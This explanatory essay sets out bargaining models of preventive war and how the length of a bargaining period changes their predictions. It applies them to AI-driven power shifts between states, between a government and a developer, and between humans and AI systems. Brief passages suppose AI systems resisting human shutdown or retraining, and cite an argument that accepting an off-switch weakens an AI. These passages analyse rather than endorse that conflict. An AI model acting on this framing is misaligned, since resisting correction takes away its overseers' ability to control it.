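# What counts as one bargaining period when AI capability grows

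## What is a bargaining period, and why does the shift in power within one matter?

The bargaining model of war is a family of models in political science that treat war as a failed negotiation. Two sides want shares of the same thing, such as territory, money or control over policy. They can agree on a division, or either can fight for the whole. The models are mathematical games. The modeller specifies who moves when, what each side knows and what every outcome is worth, then works out what rational players would do. In the versions where power changes, time is divided into rounds, or bargaining periods. In each round, the sides can make an offer, accept it or fight, and they then receive that round's benefits.

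Political scientists built these models mostly for states and for factions within them. Growth in AI capability could shift power between at least three pairs: two states, a government and an AI developer, and humans and AI systems with goals of their own. For each pair, the theory's central result concerns how far power shifts within a single period.

### Why some deal always beats fighting

The modern form of the theory goes back to *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), by the political scientist James Fearon. Both sides know beforehand that war is costly, so Fearon asks why they don't settle on roughly the terms a war would produce and keep what the fighting would have destroyed. In his example, two players may split $100 if they can agree on how. Otherwise, each can pay $20 to fight, with an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is worth $30 to each of them on average (half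 of $100, less $20), so any split that gives each player between $31 and $69 leaves both better off than a fight.

*War as a Commitment Problem* (Robert Powell, 2006) models war as a "costly lottery" over a benefit of size 1. One side wins everything with probability p, the other with probability 1 − p, and the fighting destroys a fraction d of the benefit whoever wins. If p is one third and d is 0.2, the weaker side expects 1/3 × 0.8, or about 0.27, from fighting, and the stronger side expects 2/3 × 0.8, or about 0.53. Together they expect 0.8, which is 0.2 less than they could divide by agreement. That 0.2 is the bargaining surplus, the amount left to divide after each side gets what it could expect from fighting. Any agreement that gives the weaker side between 0.27 and 0.47 is better for both sides than war.

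This holds whatever the numbers are. If one side offers its opponent exactly what the opponent expects from war, p(1 − d), it keeps 1 − p(1 − d), which is exactly d more than the (1 − p)(1 − d) it expects from war. Slantchev (2014) points out in *National Security Strategy* that even a side certain to lose has something to bargain with, because it can still inflict losses on the winner. If the prize cannot be divided, Powell argues, the sides could draw lots for it at the same odds that war would give them, and both would avoid the losses from fighting.

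Although such a deal exists, Fearon found two convincing reasons why rational sides might miss it. They may have private information about their strength or resolve and a motive to misrepresent it, or they may be unable to trust each other to keep the bargain. Powell thinks scholars have relied too heavily on private information. After a few years of civil war, each side usually knows quite well how strong the other is, yet many such wars continue. In 1939 Britain became more willing to fight as it grew surer of what Hitler wanted, which is hard to explain if uncertainty was the obstacle to a deal. Powell therefore studies games in which neither side has private information, and finds that war can still happen if power is shifting.

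### Why the deal can fail anyway

Suppose one side's chance of winning a war is growing. This rising side wants to avoid war now, while it is weak, so it would promise its opponent, the declining side, a generous share for years to come. But once it is stronger, it can demand new terms, and the declining side will have to accept them because its own prospects in a war will be poor. Both sides can foresee this, so the promise is worthless, even though both would prefer it to fighting. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. If this leads the declining side to fight now, the result is a preventive war.

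Fearon stresses that the declining side fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it expects no attack. It doesn't need to think badly of its rival either, because a rising side with ordinary motives will still use a stronger bargaining position. The declining side has a commitment problem too, since it could protect its position without war if it could credibly threaten to fight later rather than give way. One remedy in Fearon's account is for the rising side to give away or limit some sources of its new strength.

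The political scientist Jack Levy distinguishes preventive war from pre-emptive attack. In his account, pre-emptors feel they have no choice, whereas preventers want a war soon to avoid the risk of a worse one later. His example is Germany in 1914, whose leaders wanted to block the growth of Russian power. Fearon is more guarded about the same case. He argues that Russia might have wanted to promise restraint in the Balkans, but the promise would have been so plainly unenforceable that it was not worth making. Still, German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would give way, so the preventive motive probably made them more willing to risk war without causing the war by itself. Motives are still disputed in newer cases, and *Putin's Preventive War* interprets the 2022 invasion of Ukraine through the same theory.

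### Powell's one-period test

Finding how large the shift must be requires extending the model to more than one period and comparing benefits now with benefits later. Suppose a new benefit of size 1 arrives in every period. Each side values a benefit one period away at δ times a benefit today, where δ, the discount factor, is a little below 1. If a period is a year and δ is 0.96, which corresponds to a discount rate of about 4 percent, the whole stream is worth 1 + 0.96 + 0.96² + … = 1/(1 − δ) = 25. The winner of a war takes the entire stream, less the fraction d.

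Now put the rising side at p today and p′ in the next period.

1. By fighting today, the declining side can secure (1 − p)(1 − d)/(1 − δ). A peaceful offer has to be worth at least this much.
2. The most that the rising side can hand over in the present period is the whole of that period's benefit, which is 1.
3. From the next period on, the rising side can secure p′(1 − d)/(1 − δ) by force. Nobody will believe a promise that leaves it with less, because it could simply fight for more. It can therefore credibly promise only the remainder of the stream, and the declining side discounts that remainder by δ because it comes later.

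Peace is impossible if the amount in step 1 is larger than everything the rising side can offer in steps 2 and 3:

(1 − p)(1 − d)/(1 − δ) > 1 + δ[1/(1 − δ) − p′(1 − d)/(1 − δ)]

Powell writes M₁ and M₂ for what the rising and the declining side can secure by force, and B for the value of the whole stream. In these symbols, with the terms rearranged, the condition is

δM₁(t+1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)]

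On the left is the shift in power from one period to the next, measured by what the rising side could take. On the right is the bargaining surplus. Bargaining fails when the shift is larger than the surplus. Putting in the war payoffs and cancelling reduces the condition to

δp′ − p > d/(1 − d)

With p at one third, d at 0.2 and δ at 0.96, the declining side can get 13.33 of the 25 by fighting today. The table shows the most the rising side can offer, for different values of its power one year later.

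| Power next year (p′) | What the rising side could then take by force | Most it can credibly offer today | Enough to match 13.33? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 8.0 | 17.32 | yes |
| 0.50 | 10.0 | 15.40 | yes |
| 0.60 | 12.0 | 13.48 | yes, barely |
| 0.61 | 12.2 | 13.29 | no |
| 0.70 | 14.0 | 11.56 | no |

The threshold is 0.608. If the rising side's chance of winning goes from one in three to that level within the year, no promise it can make is good enough, even though a peaceful division of the 25 would leave both sides better off than a war that destroys 5 of them.

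*The Inefficient Use of Power* (Powell 2004) derives the general condition, which gives the same result another way. The condition compares the total available with the sum of what the declining side can secure today and the discounted value of what the rising side can secure tomorrow. At p′ = 0.70, that sum is 13.33 + 13.44 = 26.77, which exceeds the 25 available.

Fearon's model of preventive war has a single shift: power rises once, by an amount Δ, and then stays put. For sides that care almost as much about the next period as about this one, so that δ is close to 1, Powell's condition then becomes

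Δ(1 − d) > d

At d = 0.2, the jump has to exceed 0.25. The required jump grows with the cost of war. If war destroys a tenth of the benefit, a jump of just over 0.11 is enough, but if it destroys half or more, no jump can meet the condition, because a probability cannot rise by more than 1.

In Fearon's own formula, the declining side instead attacks when δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)², where p₁ and p₂ are the rising side's chances before and after the shift and c is the declining side's cost of war. The two formulas treat that cost differently. Fearon treats c as a one-off loss, so it becomes smaller relative to the stream of benefits as δ approaches 1. Powell objects to a cost of this kind in another of Fearon's models because it becomes negligible for very patient players, whereas losing a fraction d of the whole stream still matters however patient they are. The length of a period affects this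 because people discount a benefit one month away less than a benefit one year away, so shorter periods bring δ closer to 1.

The other assumption is about who makes the offers. In Fearon's model the rising side makes all of them, so after the shift it takes the entire surplus and leaves the declining side only what it would get from war. In Powell's reworking, the declining side makes the offers. If the rising side makes every offer in the worked example, the declining side prefers war once p′ passes about 0.36. Above 0.61, no peaceful arrangement can hold, whoever proposes it. Between the two figures, peace depends on the rules of the negotiation, so passing Powell's test does not guarantee it.

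People in a laboratory behave broadly as the theory predicts. Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) had subjects play a game with two stages, which the experimenters defined. In each stage, the rising side makes an offer and the declining side accepts or fights. Between the stages, the odds of winning a war move towards the rising side. The declining players started fewer preventive wars when the shift was smaller and when the rising side could commit itself. Communication and repeated play also reduced fighting, and high costs of war almost eliminated it when the rising side's opening offer was large enough.

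### What power means for each pair of bargainers

The derivation does not require armies. Powell's 2004 paper defines power as what a side can "lock in" without the other's consent, by military, economic, legal or political means, while destroying some of what is in dispute. He applies this definition to coups, secessionist wars and party politics. In one case, which he takes from Rui de Figueiredo, a weak party that happens to hold office wages a kind of preventive war by protecting its policies with rigid procedures it would rather not have, because it expects its opponents to overturn anything it leaves open.

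For two states, power has its usual meaning, the probability that the state gaining from AI would win a war fought now. Writers on AI have discussed this pair most directly. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's argument to the period before one state develops superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) and puts more weight on commitment problems than on private information. The essay calls the likely result pre-emptive war, but in Levy's terms it would be preventive war, because the attack is meant to avoid a later loss of power.

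Fighting between a government and a developer would be a contest of legal and economic force. The government can legislate, prosecute or take control of the company, and the developer can litigate, move its operations or withhold its systems. Power is the probability that the developer, as the rising side, would get its way if that contest took place now, and d is the value that both would lose through delay, legal costs and abandoned work. Unlike states, a government and a developer have courts that can enforce an agreement between them, so the commitment problem should be milder. It would still exist, though, because one Congress cannot bind the next, which Powell lists among the reasons promises fail, and because a developer strong enough to ignore a court is in much the same position as a state.

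For humans and AI systems with goals of their own, power would be the probability that the systems would prevail if humans tried now to shut them down or retrain them and the systems resisted. The model fits this case less closely. It assumes that each side acts as one player, knows the odds, discounts the future at the same rate as its opponent and can enjoy its share of a peaceful division. We do not know whether AI systems would meet any of these assumptions, and humanity does not obviously act as one player.

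### A test without a clock

For any pair, p, d and the yearly discount rate refer to something outside the model, and an analyst can at least try to estimate them. The period is different, because nothing in the derivation required it to be a year. The example used a year because a yearly discount factor was convenient.

The choice of period can reverse the result of the test even when the history is the same. Suppose the rising side's power grows in equal steps from one third to 0.9 over ten years, with d still at 0.2. If a period is a year, power shifts by less than 0.06 per period, and no year comes close to meeting Powell's condition. This does not show that a peaceful deal exists, because bargaining must also fail in some cases that do not meet the condition. If the whole decade is one period, the discount factor falls to about 0.66 and the threshold rises to about 0.88, but power reaches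 0.9 in a single step, so bargaining must fail.

Powell applies the same condition to economic growth, which changes the balance between states over years, and to the advantage of striking first, where power shifts merely because a side stopped to make an offer when it could have attacked. In the 2004 paper he recalls having suggested earlier that differences in economic growth shift military power too slowly to explain wars in this way, and adds that plausible values for such simple models are very hard to find. Krainin (2015) disagrees, arguing that slow shifts can cause preventive war if they persist. Powell's judgement also depends on the period chosen, because growth that is barely noticeable over one year can be very large over twenty.

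## Does the prediction change if the same stretch of time is divided into shorter periods?

Powell's one-period test can give opposite answers about the same history, depending on how the analyst divides it into periods. His 1999 model of preventive war, as restated in his 2004 paper, shows why. The rising side's chance of winning grows by the same amount Δ in each of T periods and then stops growing. Bargaining is certain to fail if Δ is larger than the two sides' combined costs of fighting and both sides are patient enough. T does not appear in this condition, so for the same Δ the prediction is the same whether the rise lasts twenty periods or two, although the longer rise leaves the declining side far weaker.

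Krainin's *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power* (2015) gives a test that accounts for the whole rise in power. Powell and Krainin both write about pairs of states, but their calculations use only power, the cost of war and the discount rate. The calculations therefore also apply to a government and a developer, or to humans and AI systems, as far as the model fits them.

### Krainin's multi-period test

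In Krainin's model, power can shift over any number of periods, and both sides know in advance how it will shift. His Proposition 2 gives a sufficient condition for war. In the notation of the earlier derivation, with p₀ for the rising side's power today and pₙ for its power n periods from now, the reasoning goes like this:

1. By fighting today, the declining side can secure (1 − p₀)(1 − d)/(1 − δ), as before.
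2. Suppose the sides keep the peace for n periods. The most the declining side can receive in that time is the whole benefit of every period, which is worth (1 − δⁿ)/(1 − δ) today.
3. After n periods, the rising side can secure pₙ(1 − d)/(1 − δ) by force. The declining side can expect at most the rest of the stream from then on, and that remainder is worth δⁿ[1 − pₙ(1 − d)]/(1 − δ) today.

Lasting peace is impossible if the amount in step 1 is larger than the amounts in steps 2 and 3 together. Most of the terms cancel, which leaves

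δⁿpₙ − p₀ > d/(1 − d)

With n = 1, this is Powell's test. War follows if the condition holds for any n, so Krainin's test identifies every war that Powell's does, and others too. If power never changes, the left side is negative and the condition cannot hold.

For the ten-year rise from one third to 0.9, Powell's test predicted war when the whole decade was one period, but not when each period was a year. With yearly periods and n = 10, the left side of Krainin's condition is 0.665 × 0.9 − 0.333, or 0.265. That is above the threshold of 0.25, so Krainin's condition predicts war even with yearly periods.

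Solving the condition for pₙ gives the slowest growth in p that still makes war certain. With the values used so far (p₀ = 1/3, d = 0.2, δ = 0.96), p has to grow by 82 percent if the shift takes one year, but only by 9 percent a year if it takes twelve years. The growth rates in the table are percentages of p itself, not percentage points.

| Length of the rise | Slowest yearly growth in p that makes war certain | Power at the end of the rise |
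|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 82% | 0.61 |
| 2 years | 38% | 0.63 |
| 4 years | 20% | 0.69 |
| 6 years | 14% | 0.75 |
| 8 years | 12% | 0.81 |
| 10 years | 10% | 0.88 |
| 12 years | 9% | 0.95 |

At 9 percent a year, the rising side goes from winning one war in three to winning nineteen in twenty over the twelve years. A longer rise has to be larger in total because the declining side discounts distant losses. The power that the rising side must reach therefore goes up by about 4 percent with each extra year, and after a little over thirteen years it would have to exceed 1, which is impossible. No rise from one third that takes longer than that can meet the condition, however steady it is.

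### When the war starts

Krainin's condition rules out lasting peace, but he points out that a power shift may not cause war until after the first period. He gives a separate condition for when the fighting starts.

The declining side compares fighting now with fighting one period later. If it waits, it can receive at most the whole of the present period's benefit, and it then has to fight with worse odds. It does better to fight now if

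δpₜ₊₁ − pₜ > (1 − δ)d/(1 − d)

The left side is the same as in Powell's test, but the threshold is much lower, at 0.01 instead of 0.25 with the usual values. It is lower because postponing a war by a year saves only that year's share of the losses, whereas avoiding the war altogether saves all of them. A rise from one third to about 0.36 within the year is enough to make waiting a mistake for a declining side that would otherwise fight next year. The same figure came up earlier as the point at which the declining side prefers war if the rising side makes every offer.

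As long as power rises more slowly than this, there is always a division of the present period's benefit that both sides prefer to immediate war. Suppose the rising side's power stays at one third for three years and then climbs to 0.70 in the fourth. The multi-period test is met from the first day, since 0.849 × 0.70 − 0.333 = 0.261. But power is not shifting yet, so the declining side loses nothing by waiting if it receives at least 53 percent of the benefits in the meantime, the share it could expect from fighting. Both sides can gain by delaying the war until just before the climb. An observer could easily mistake the three quiet years for a stable settlement.

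### Is real growth fast enough?

Powell doubts that economic growth shifts power fast enough to cause war, and how far Krainin's longer test answers that doubt depends on how much war destroys. Suppose that p is the rising state's share of the two states' combined resources, and that its rival starts out twice as large. If war destroys a fifth of what is in dispute, Powell's one-period test with yearly periods requires the rising state to triple in size relative to its rival within a year. Krainin's test requires it to outgrow the rival by about 30 percent a year for nine years, which is much less extreme but still far faster than ordinary economic growth. If war destroys only 5 percent, the requirement falls to 34 percent in one year under Powell's test and to about 11 percent a year for eleven years under Krainin's. Powell's doubt about economic growth therefore largely survives the longer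 test when war is very destructive, but it becomes much weaker when war destroys little.

Leaders act on the power they expect their rival to have, and past changes in power may be a poor guide to what they expect. *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* gives this as the reason the theory is so hard to evaluate with data, since a test would have to measure leaders' expectations, not just observed power. Small yearly changes in the past do not show that leaders expected only small changes to come, and a large cumulative shift that nobody foresaw could not have given anyone a reason to attack early.

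### The same test in calendar time

Krainin's condition is still expressed in periods. The conversion to calendar time below and all the figures that follow are new calculations based on it.

Let a period last h years, and let r be the yearly discount rate. The discount factor for one period is then exp(−rh). A yearly factor of 0.96 corresponds to r = 0.041. A date L years from now is L/h periods away, so discounting back from it means multiplying exp(−rh) by itself L/h times, which gives exp(−rL). The length of the period has dropped out. If p(L) is the rising side's power L years from now, war follows if, for some L,

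exp(−rL) × p(L) − p(0) > d/(1 − d)

The start condition can be treated the same way. Over a very short period, it becomes a condition on how fast power is rising at that moment:

yearly rise in p > r × [p + d/(1 − d)]

With d at 0.2 and the rising side's power at one third, the declining side prefers fighting now to fighting slightly later only if the rising side gains more than 2.4 percentage points of power a year. If the rising side's power is 0.9, the threshold is 4.7 points a year.

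Suppose the rising side's power climbs steadily from one third to 0.70 in one year, with the usual cost of war and yearly discounting. The table shows the value of each test when the analyst divides that year in different ways. Each test predicts war if its value is above 0.25.

| Length of a period | One-period test: largest value in any period | War predicted? | Multi-period test: value over the whole year | War predicted? |
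|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.339 | yes | 0.339 | yes |
| 6 months | 0.173 | no | 0.339 | yes |
| 3 months | 0.087 | no | 0.339 | yes |
| 1 month | 0.029 | no | 0.339 | yes |
| 1 week | 0.007 | no | 0.339 | yes |

The rise is the same in every row. The one-period test stops predicting war because it covers only one period ahead, and so overestimates what the rising side can promise. After the first quarter, the rising side's power is 0.425, and it could take 34 percent of the remaining benefits by force. The quarterly test therefore counts the other 66 percent as benefits the rising side could credibly promise to its opponent. But nine months later the rising side will be able to take 56 percent, and it will not keep a promise that leaves it with less. If we count only what it can still promise at the end of the year, the declining side can get at most 46 percent of the total by keeping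 the peace, compared with 53 percent by fighting at once.

As periods get shorter, the one-period test becomes a test for sudden jumps. With weekly periods, power would have to rise by about 25 percentage points within a single week to meet it. If power rises smoothly, an analyst can always choose periods short enough that the rise fails the test. Powell's condition is only sufficient for war, so his mathematics still holds, but it would be a mistake to take a small shift per period as evidence that the sides are safe.

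The length of the period doesn't affect the prediction only if the analyst adjusts everything else that depends on it. Suppose the analyst divides the year into weeks but leaves the discount factor at 0.96 per period. The sides then value benefits a year away at 12 percent of present ones. The multi-period test no longer predicts war, because the new model describes two very impatient sides.

Probabilities per period have to change as well. In Fearon's model of secessionist war, as Powell describes it, the government is weak in any given round with a small probability ε, and the rebels know that it will probably be strong again in the next round. If a round is a year, the rebels' opportunity usually lasts about a year. If the modeller shortens the round to a week and keeps the same ε, the equations look the same but describe a different conflict, in which the opportunity usually lasts about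 a week.

Making periods longer can change the prediction for another reason. In the model, neither side can reopen a division or start a war until the period ends, so a long period works like a guaranteed truce. If a period lasts five years in the example, the declining side can receive all the benefits for five years before it faces an opponent with a power of 0.70. That is worth up to 54 percent of the total, compared with the 53 percent it could get by fighting, so the test no longer predicts war. An analyst can therefore use periods as short as they like, but none longer than the time for which the sides can bind themselves.

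### Stretching the rise over more years

Slowing the rise is different from dividing a year into shorter periods, though the two are easily confused. If the same rise from one third to 0.70 takes two years instead of one, the declining side can collect benefits for longer before its position becomes poor, and it discounts the bad years more heavily. The value of the multi-period test falls from 0.339 to 0.312. It is 0.286 for a three-year rise and 0.261 for a four-year rise, and it drops below 0.25 at about four and a half years. Beyond that point the test no longer predicts war, whether the sides bargain yearly or weekly.

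Larger rises can take much longer. If power climbs from 0.1 to 0.9, the limit is about 23 years, an average gain of 3.5 percentage points a year. From the same starting point, the one-period test with yearly periods predicts war only if power rises by more than 26 points in the first year.

These limits are sensitive to the two values that are hardest to estimate:

- **Discounting.** The limit is inversely proportional to r. With a yearly factor of 0.98, the rise from one third to 0.70 can take nine years and still make war certain, but with a factor of 0.90 it can take only about 21 months.
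- **The cost of war.** If war destroys a tenth of what is in dispute instead of a fifth, the limit for this rise goes up from four and a half years to about eleven. If war destroys more than 27 percent, the test does not predict war even if the whole rise happens overnight.

A rise that takes longer than the limit can still lead to war. If the rising side makes every offer, the start condition alone is enough to cause war. A steady rise from one third to 0.70 then leads to war if it takes less than about fifteen years. Here too, the result depends on the speed of the rise in calendar time, not on how often the sides meet.

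### What the result assumes

The sides are assumed to have complete information, which means that neither knows something the other does not. They can still be uncertain about how the rise will turn out, because Powell's general condition uses the expected value of what each side will be able to secure. If both sides think the rising side is equally likely to end up with a power of 0.5 or 0.9, the test uses the average, 0.70.

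Dong (2023) studies a case of this kind in a working paper on delay tactics. A rising state wants to finish its rise without a war, so it has a reason to prolong talks. Its opponent cannot tell at first whether a delay is deliberate, because some delays have ordinary causes. Dong finds that this uncertainty may reduce the risk of war for a while. As the delay gets longer, the opponent infers that it is probably intentional, and preventive war follows. In this model, the length of the talks affects the outcome because the opponent learns from it. The calendar-time test includes only discounting and the path of power, so its finding that period length doesn't matter applies to sides that have nothing left to learn about each other.

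Krainin's prediction also requires that power shift on a fixed schedule, whatever the sides agree. Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, asks why a rising state would not reduce its own future power, as states have done when they abandoned arms programmes or accepted demilitarised zones. According to Monteiro, in *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?*, large and rapid shifts caused by economic growth are rare, and most result from military investment. His article with Alexandre Debs concludes that such investment does not lead to war if everyone can see it, because the state knows its adversaries would attack before the investment made it stronger, and so does not invest. On this account, preventive war requires some uncertainty about what the rising state is doing, and complete information would prevent the war that Krainin's test predicts.

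The effect of dividing a shift in power into smaller steps depends on what drives the shift. In a game by Fearon, which Powell discusses in his 2006 paper, the sides bargain over territory that is itself a source of military strength, so each concession weakens the declining side for the next round. The sides still never fight if small concessions cause only small changes in power. Each demand leaves the declining side as well off as fighting would, so it gives way every time. Small steps prevent fighting here because power shifts only when the declining side agrees to a concession. If power instead shifts as time passes, the declining side cannot stop the shift by refusing, and dividing the shift into small steps changes nothing.

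In Powell's treatment of first strikes, a side's chance of winning is higher by f if it attacks first and lower by f if its opponent does. Stopping to make an offer therefore shifts the chance of winning by 2f in the opponent's favour. The shift comes from the move itself, not the time it takes, so it is as large when offers take a minute as when they take a year. For very patient sides, bargaining fails if 2f(1 − d) > d.

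Shorter periods can even lead to war here. Suppose two equally strong sides each have a 63 percent chance of winning if they attack first and a 37 percent chance if they are attacked, and war destroys a fifth of what is in dispute. If each offer takes a year, the value of Powell's test is 0.235 and bargaining need not fail. If each offer takes a week, the value is 0.259, which is above the threshold of 0.25. The declining side is whichever side has just passed up the chance to attack. The extra danger comes entirely from discounting. The opponent has to wait one period to use its advantage, and a year's wait reduces the value of that advantage more than a week's wait does.

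Finally, the benefits have to arrive over time. The rising side can hand over this year's benefits now, but it can only promise next year's, which do not exist yet. Powell finds the same limit in Acemoglu and Robinson's model of coups, in which a poor majority in power wants to keep a rich elite from staging a coup during an economic crisis. The majority cannot set taxes below zero, so one year of low taxes may not be enough to buy the elite off. It would have to keep taxes low for several years, but once the crisis passes and the threat of a coup disappears, it will want to raise them again.

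Many of these wars would be avoidable if the rising side could make a large payment in advance that it could never take back. In the one-year example, the benefits are worth 25 years of income in total. The declining side gets 13.33 from fighting and at most 11.56 from keeping the peace. A payment worth about 1.8 years of income, from resources outside the dispute, would close the gap. The rising side would be willing to pay this, since peace would still be worth about 11.7 to it, compared with 6.7 from a war fought today.

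### If the disputed benefits grow

So far, every year has brought the same benefit. Powell's general condition already allows for benefits that change over time, because it uses the present value of the whole stream. If the benefits grow at a steady yearly rate g, a benefit L years away is larger by exp(gL), while discounting reduces its value by exp(−rL). The two effects combine into exp(−(r − g)L), so the growth rate is simply subtracted from the discount rate:

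exp(−(r − g)L) × p(L) − p(0) > d/(1 − d)

In the start condition, r − g also replaces r. A slow shift now meets both thresholds more easily, because there is most to divide in the later years, when the declining side will be weak. The table gives the longest rise that still makes war certain, with the same cost of war and yearly discount factor as before.

| Yearly growth of the benefits | Rise from 1/3 to 0.70 | Rise from 0.1 to 0.9 |
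|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.5 years | 23 years |
| 2% | 9 years | 45 years |
| 3% | 17 years | 87 years |

If the benefits grow as fast as the sides discount them, war follows if power eventually rises by more than d/(1 − d), however long that takes. If the benefits grow faster than that, the value of the stream is infinite and the formula no longer makes sense.

This matters for all three pairs of bargainers, because AI systems that shift power between them may also increase the total they have to divide. A forecast of faster economic growth would then make a slow rise more dangerous, even if the path of p stayed the same.

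The calculation assumes, however, that the benefits grow as fast after a war as they would in peace. If war also slows growth, the total loss can be far larger than d. For example, if the benefits would grow at 3 percent a year in peace but only 2 percent after a war that also destroys a fifth of them at once, the war destroys 58 percent of the value of the whole stream, and no shift in power can meet the test. For the rise from one third to 0.70, a permanent loss of about a tenth of a percentage point of growth is enough to stop the test from predicting war at any speed. A low value of r − g makes the distant future matter more to both sides, so it increases the damage from slower growth after a war as well as the damage from losing power.

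## What sets the length of a bargaining period in practice?

The multi-period test gives the same answer however finely an analyst divides the years, but only if the sides can see power shifting and act on it at any moment. Real governments, companies and armies need time to do both. One period in a model stands for at least five things that take different amounts of time in practice: exchanging an offer and an answer, receiving benefits, noticing that power has changed, preparing and using force, and carrying out an agreement. In the simplest models, each happens once per period, so the modeller treats them all as equally long.

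### Five durations in one period

An offer and an answer can take very little time. On 23 July 1914 Austria-Hungary gave Serbia 48 hours to accept its demands, and Serbia replied just before the deadline. The offer interval limits how many proposals the sides can try before power shifts or one of them attacks. This limit matters most when the sides are unsure about each other, because the proposer can then learn from a refusal. In the complete-information models of Powell and Krainin, a refusal reveals nothing new, so exchanging offers faster doesn't help.

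Benefits usually arrive as a continuous flow. The Suez Canal, for example, earned tolls from every passing ship. Britain, France and Israel attacked Egypt in 1956 after it nationalised the canal. The speed of the flow limits how much the rising side can give up while it is still weak. With a yearly discount factor of 0.96, one year's benefits are worth 4 percent of the whole stream, and one month's are worth about a third of 1 percent.

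Noticing a change in power can take years. After Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, Iraq secretly kept working towards a weapon, and international inspectors discovered how far it had got only after the 1991 Gulf War. Whether the declining side fights or settles depends on how long it takes to notice the shift, because it can respond only to a shift it has seen or expects.

Preparing for war also takes time. Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990, and the coalition led by the United States began its air campaign five and a half months later. The fighting often lasts longer. Powell cites a count of 78 interstate wars between 1816 and 1985, which lasted about fifteen months on average. In his model, however, war is a lottery that produces a winner at once.

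The longer the declining side takes to prepare, the worse its odds when it fights. Suppose the rising side's power grows from one third to 0.70 in one year, and war would destroy a fifth of what is in dispute. The multi-period test predicts war if the declining side can attack immediately. If it starts to mobilise only when the rise begins, and needs more than about three months, the test no longer predicts war, because the rising side's power has reached 0.43 by the time its opponent is ready. The declining side is then more likely to give way, but it also has less to protect.

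The last duration is the time needed to carry out an agreement, plus how long the agreement then holds. On 30 September 1938, Britain, France and Italy agreed at Munich that Germany could take the Sudetenland from Czechoslovakia. German troops occupied it within about ten days. Less than six months later, Germany broke the settlement and occupied Prague. The commitment problem depends on how long a deal holds, because a promise that one side can soon break is worth little, even if the other side carries out its part quickly.

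Carrying out a deal can also shift power by itself, as in Fearon's game about territory. Powell's examples are Czechoslovakia in 1938 and the Golan Heights in 1967. If a small concession includes a mountain pass or a river line, the new owner's chance of winning may jump. Powell finds that when both sides are patient, such a jump makes war certain only if it meets the same one-period test as any other sudden rise, which requires 25 percentage points at the usual cost of war. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), the philosopher Simon Goldstein describes a similar problem between humans and AI systems with their own goals. He argues that an AI system that agrees to let humans keep an off-switch becomes less powerful by doing so, which would make compromise unusually difficult.

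### The case for short periods

Krainin remarks that a period only needs to be long enough for an exchange of offers or a flow of benefits. By that standard, it could last a day or less.

Theorists who study how wars end have another reason to keep periods short. If each round lasted six months, a model could produce a two-year war by having one side refuse four offers. Fearon and Jin (2021), in *Armed Conflict Bargaining*, let offers follow one another quickly so that delays between offers cannot explain the fighting. They accept that the time needed to prepare offers may matter in some wars, but do not think it is usually the main limit on how long wars last.

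Fearon and Jin's model has a government and a rebel group, although they note that it could equally describe two states, or a union and a firm. In each round the government offers the rebels a share of territory or revenue. If the rebels refuse, the two sides fight for a round, which may end in victory for either side or in no result. The rebels know whether they are weak or strong, but the government does not. Fearon and Jin calculate how long war lasts, if it breaks out, for different kinds of private information and different intervals between offers.

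| What only the rebels know | Offers | Average length of war | Longest possible war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their costs of fighting | monthly | 2 months | 3 months |
| Their costs of fighting | daily | a few days | 3 days |
| Also a small difference in their chance of victory | monthly | 4.4 months | 9 months |
| Also a small difference in their chance of victory | daily | 3.2 months | 6.6 months |
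| Also whether the government can defeat them at all | monthly | 15 months | 35 months |
| Also whether the government can defeat them at all | weekly | 12 months | 33 months |

If the rebels' only secret is how much they lose by fighting, rapid offers almost eliminate war. The government would rather settle with either weak or strong rebels than fight, so it will improve an offer that the rebels refuse. Weak rebels foresee this and hold out, because they lose little by waiting a short time. The government gains hardly anything by starting low, so it soon offers terms that even strong rebels accept. Economists call this the Coase conjecture, after a similar result about sellers who cannot commit to keeping their prices high.

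Secrets about military strength have a different effect, because the government's prospects in a war then depend on which type of rebels it faces. Terms good enough for strong rebels may be worse for the government than fighting weak ones. The government therefore raises its offers slowly to avoid offering too much, like someone buying a used car from a seller who knows the car's faults. The difference in strength can be tiny. In the table's middle rows, strong rebels win 51 percent of their wars that end in a military victory, and weak rebels win 49 percent of theirs.

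Fearon and Jin also show why faster offers do not remove this delay. As the offer interval shrinks towards zero, the length of the war depends on

T = ln(1/A)/(r + λ)

Here r is the yearly discount rate, and λ is the yearly rate at which fighting with a weak group would reach a military result. A is what the government and weak rebels would save by settling, divided by the gap between what strong and weak rebels can expect from fighting. When A is below 1, the government would regret some deals. A war can then last at most 2T if surviving a round of fighting reveals nothing about the rebels' strength, and at most T if it reveals something. In the 51–49 case, A is 0.75, r is 0.05 and λ is 1, so 2T is about 6.6 months, as in the table. The formula does not include the offer interval.

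All of this assumes that the government keeps to a deal once the rebels accept it. *Fighting rather than Bargaining* (Fearon 2007) drops that assumption. In its model, the government can commit to a deal for only one round, so as the length of a round goes to zero, the length of the commitment does too. If weak rebels accept an offer that strong rebels would refuse, they reveal their weakness and get worse terms in the next round. Weak rebels would need a large payment in advance to accept such an offer, but strong rebels could take the same payment and then go back to war.

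The government therefore cannot use offers to find out which group it faces. It makes proposals it knows the rebels will refuse, and keeps fighting. If the rebels survive long enough, the government concludes that they are probably strong and offers terms either group would accept. Fearon finds that the fighting can last a long time even as the time between offers approaches zero.

In many wars, months or years pass without an offer that has any chance of success. Fearon's example of a pure commitment problem is the Second World War. From January 1943 the Allies demanded unconditional surrender, largely because they did not believe a deal with Hitler would be enforceable, so more frequent proposals would have made no difference.

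Even a model with rapid offers can need a separate assumption about the time between battles. Fearon and Jin describe an earlier model by Powell in which that time is fixed and the sides can exchange any number of offers before the next battle. In their own model, battles can also follow one another quickly, or fighting can be continuous. The timing of battles affects how fast the sides learn, because a battle reveals strength in a way that a refusal may not, and the speed of offers does not determine how fast fighting reveals it.

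As in the earlier results, a large enough shift in power causes war even when offers are instantaneous and neither side has private information. A short offer interval also does not guarantee a quick settlement when strength is private. Goldstein expects this to be a serious problem between humans and AI systems with their own goals, because nobody knows how to turn a score on an AI benchmark into a chance of winning a conflict.

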